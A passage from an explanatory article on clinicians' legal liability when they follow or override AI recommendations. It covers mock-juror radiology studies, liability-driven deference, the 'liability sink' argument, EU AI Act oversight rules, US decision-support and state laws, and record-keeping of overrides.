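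When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, all three groups rated accepting and rejecting it about equally. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that liability doesn't necessarily discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice, as some legal scholars had feared. But the result is not very precise, because they counted two ratings as equivalent if they differed by less than half a standard deviation. Among the Americans, that was about 0.8 points, which is more than the 0.71-point penalty for rejecting standard advice.

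The study used only one story, and nearly half of the American participants did not complete the survey or failed its checks. The physicians worked at academic hospitals and may have had less forensic experience than real court experts. But the main American result repeats an earlier finding by Kevin Tobia and colleagues, who, HealthExec reports, used the same four scenarios with about 2,000 American adults.

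Whether a doctor reads a scan before seeing the AI's output can also change how jurors judge an override. In a March 2026 study in *Nature Health*, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 mock jurors considered a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI had correctly flagged. Nearly 75% thought he had failed in his duty of care when he read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's alarm, compared with 53% when he read it both before and after.

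He made the same mistake both times, so the second reading made jurors view him more favorably but didn't help the patient. But the legally safer workflow is also the one Rosenbacke and others recommend for medical reasons. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether reading twice would also reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality.

An earlier study by the same group tested the effect of the AI's finding itself. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 people judged cases in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or a chest abnormality. The table gives the results for the brain bleed cases.

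| What jurors learned about the AI | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| There was no AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and jurors saw how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The AI hurt the radiologist's defence much more when it found the bleed than it helped when it missed the bleed too. Jurors were more sympathetic when they were told about the AI's mistakes, and the lead author, Michael Bernstein, suggests that people otherwise tend to think of AI as magic. A lawyer defending an override should therefore tell the jury how often the system's alarms are false. In the earlier example with 1% prevalence, eleven out of twelve alarms would be false.

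### Choosing the worse treatment for legal cover

Suppose a clinician thinks treatment A has an 80% chance of being right for a patient and treatment B has a 20% chance. The system recommends B. She still thinks A is better, but she gives B because she expects a court to blame her more for harm if she rejects the advice than if she follows it.

Whether this is bad medicine depends on when she made the estimate. Suppose she made it before seeing the output, and the system picks the right treatment 90% of the time. Among 100 such patients, it would recommend B correctly for 18 and wrongly for 8. B would then be right for 69% of the patients who get that recommendation, and she should give B for medical reasons. If the system is right only 70% of the time, the figure is 37%, and she should give A.

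If her 80% estimate already accounts for the output and is well calibrated, giving B means choosing the wrong treatment for 80 of every 100 such patients instead of 20. Giving B may not protect her legally either. Suppose every wrong treatment leads to a claim, and she loses 75% of these claims if she rejected the system's advice but only 50% if she followed it. These rates are loosely based on the brain bleed study.

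| Chance that A is right | Wrong treatments per 100 if she gives A | Wrong treatments if she gives B | Claims lost if she gives A | Claims lost if she gives B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 80 | 15 | 40 |
| 60% | 40 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 55% | 45 | 55 | 34 | 28 |

On these figures, the legal protection from deferring to the system helps her only when the decision is close. At 80%, deferring makes her more likely to lose a claim, because she harms so many more patients. At 55%, she loses about six fewer claims by deferring, but ten more patients get the wrong treatment. Close decisions may be much more common, since a system that has passed its tests should seldom recommend something plainly wrong. A frightened clinician may not do this calculation, and may defer even at 80%.

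The incentive is stronger when following the system is unlikely to lead to a claim. If an AI flags 100 brain scans that a radiologist considers normal, and two of them do show a bleed, she can avoid both possible lawsuits by ordering more tests for all 100 patients. The other 98 have tests they didn't need, but few of them will sue over that. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both radiology studies, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients face anxiety and further tests as a result.

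In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, an interview study about psychiatry, doctors were similarly wary of the legal risk when their own assessment didn't match an AI recommendation. One asked, "how do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?"

### The clinician as a liability sink

Lawton and colleagues call the clinician a "liability sink" because she may absorb legal blame for an AI system's mistakes as a heat sink absorbs heat. They compare her to the driver of a partly automated car. In many Tesla collisions, the Autopilot software gave up control less than a second before impact, so the driver had no time to prevent the crash but may still have been liable for it.

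Their argument depends on how much easier it is to sue a clinician than a developer in England. A patient who sues a developer under product liability law has to identify a defect in an opaque system and prove that it caused the harm. The relevant law, from 1987, doesn't seem to cover software supplied without hardware. Under that law, courts also assess a product as it was when supplied, so a fault introduced by a later update may not count. A patient who sues a clinician still has to prove that the care was negligent and caused the injury, but this takes less evidence because the clinician's part in the harm is easier to trace. The clinician's employer is responsible for the negligence and can afford to pay.

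In theory, the clinician or her employer could then recover some of the money from the developer. They would first have to prove that the developer was liable too, which raises the same difficulties, and the developer's contract may rule out such a claim.

The hospital usually pays when a clinician is sued, but *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* argues that the lawsuit still harms her personally and professionally. The article adds that developers who never pay for wrong outputs have less reason to prevent them. This is persuasive about developers' incentives, but it doesn't show that clinicians should escape liability, since a doctor who ignores clear symptoms because a system reported "low risk" has made her own mistake.

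*Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) reports that NHS clinicians who took part in simulated consultations with actors and a mock AI system widely expected to be liable whatever the system recommended. One doubted that she would "put my GMC registration on the line" for its statistics. (The General Medical Council, or GMC, licenses British doctors.) The white paper recommends that AI tools give clinicians information but no treatment recommendations until the government reforms product liability. It argues that a clinician who rejects a recommendation will have to justify that decision under cross-examination if the patient comes to harm.

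Removing the recommendation would help with treatments that depend on the patient's values. It would help a radiologist less, because a lawyer could ask why she ignored a 90% risk of a bleed just as easily as why she ignored an alarm. Sharing liability with developers would address the problem more directly. The European Union has revised its product liability rules to cover software, including AI, and member states must apply the new rules to products sold from December 2026. According to the white paper, these reforms don't extend to the UK.

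### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is, or is part of, a medical device that needs an independent assessment before sale. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override the output. Article 26 requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

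Article 14 therefore lets the clinician override an output but doesn't specify when she should. Critics find the same gap in non-binding ethical guidance. The article's requirements could still help her in a dispute. If a hospital gave her no training on a system and 30 seconds to review each output, she could argue that the hospital had failed to provide real oversight.

She can't yet rely on these rules for most medical AI. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm CMS. High-risk systems that the Act lists separately, including software for triaging emergency patients, have until 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation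 of the EU AI Act* also expects the main rules to be fully in place by August 2028. Until then, the EU's medical device rules and each country's negligence law continue to apply.

### American rules on decision support

In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images, and it must let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them. In January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on how it applies these conditions, relaxing its approach to software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

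PE-TER would probably not qualify. If it analyses the CT scan itself, it is a device. Even if it used only the radiologist's written report, Dr Parker couldn't review how it weighed the earlier bleeding. An exempt system might let her see which guideline and patient facts led to the recommendation.

The exemption encourages developers to show their reasoning, but it can add to the clinician's legal burden. It rests on the assumption that she reviews the basis for each recommendation. If she is too busy to do so and follows a wrong one, a lawyer can argue that she did not use the software as intended. Lawton and colleagues observe that developers can get a product to market faster and more cheaply by presenting it as clinical support.

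State laws add their own requirements. Since September 2025, Texas has allowed practitioners to use AI for diagnosis and treatment recommendations if they stay within the scope of their licence, review the records it creates and tell patients they are using it. An Illinois law of August 2025 bars AI from making therapeutic decisions independently in psychotherapy and requires a licensed professional to approve any treatment plan AI generates. In California, insurers can refuse care as medically unnecessary only if a licensed physician or other qualified professional makes the decision, so they can't leave it to an algorithm. Utah has moved in the opposite direction with its prescription programme.

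These laws mostly govern who must make or review a decision. None of the three specifies how much weight a doctor should give an output she disagrees with, so she still has to rely on the ordinary standard of care.

### Recording why the clinician followed or rejected an output

Good records help a court distinguish a reasoned override from a careless one. Berz discusses English cases on missing records. In *Keefe*, an employer had failed to carry out required noise measurements, so the court looked more favourably on the worker's evidence. In *Shawe-Lincoln*, the absence of a call log did not count against the defendant, because there was no duty to keep one. Berz thinks courts could apply the same reasoning to a hospital that fails to keep a system's outputs when it has a duty to. The AI Act will create such a duty by requiring hospitals to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for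 at least six months.

The log would show what PE-TER recommended but not why Dr Parker disagreed. In less than a minute, she could add a short note: "Stable, previous gastrointestinal bleed, small clot. Discussed anticoagulation, patient prefers monitoring. Repeat assessment tomorrow." A court or a colleague could then check her reasons.

In 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards in the United States issued guidance that individual boards can choose to adopt. Under this guidance, physicians who depart from an AI's recommendation should document their reasons and be ready to defend them. Physicians who follow the recommendation should be ready to explain why, and following it without a rationale may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well.

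The guidance rightly calls for reasons whether the physician follows the system or overrides it, but it explicitly calls for a written record only when the physician disagrees. That makes following the system slightly less work. It also limits what hospitals can learn. In the melanoma study, a form required only after an override would have recorded nothing about the 64 readings in which physicians gave up a correct diagnosis.
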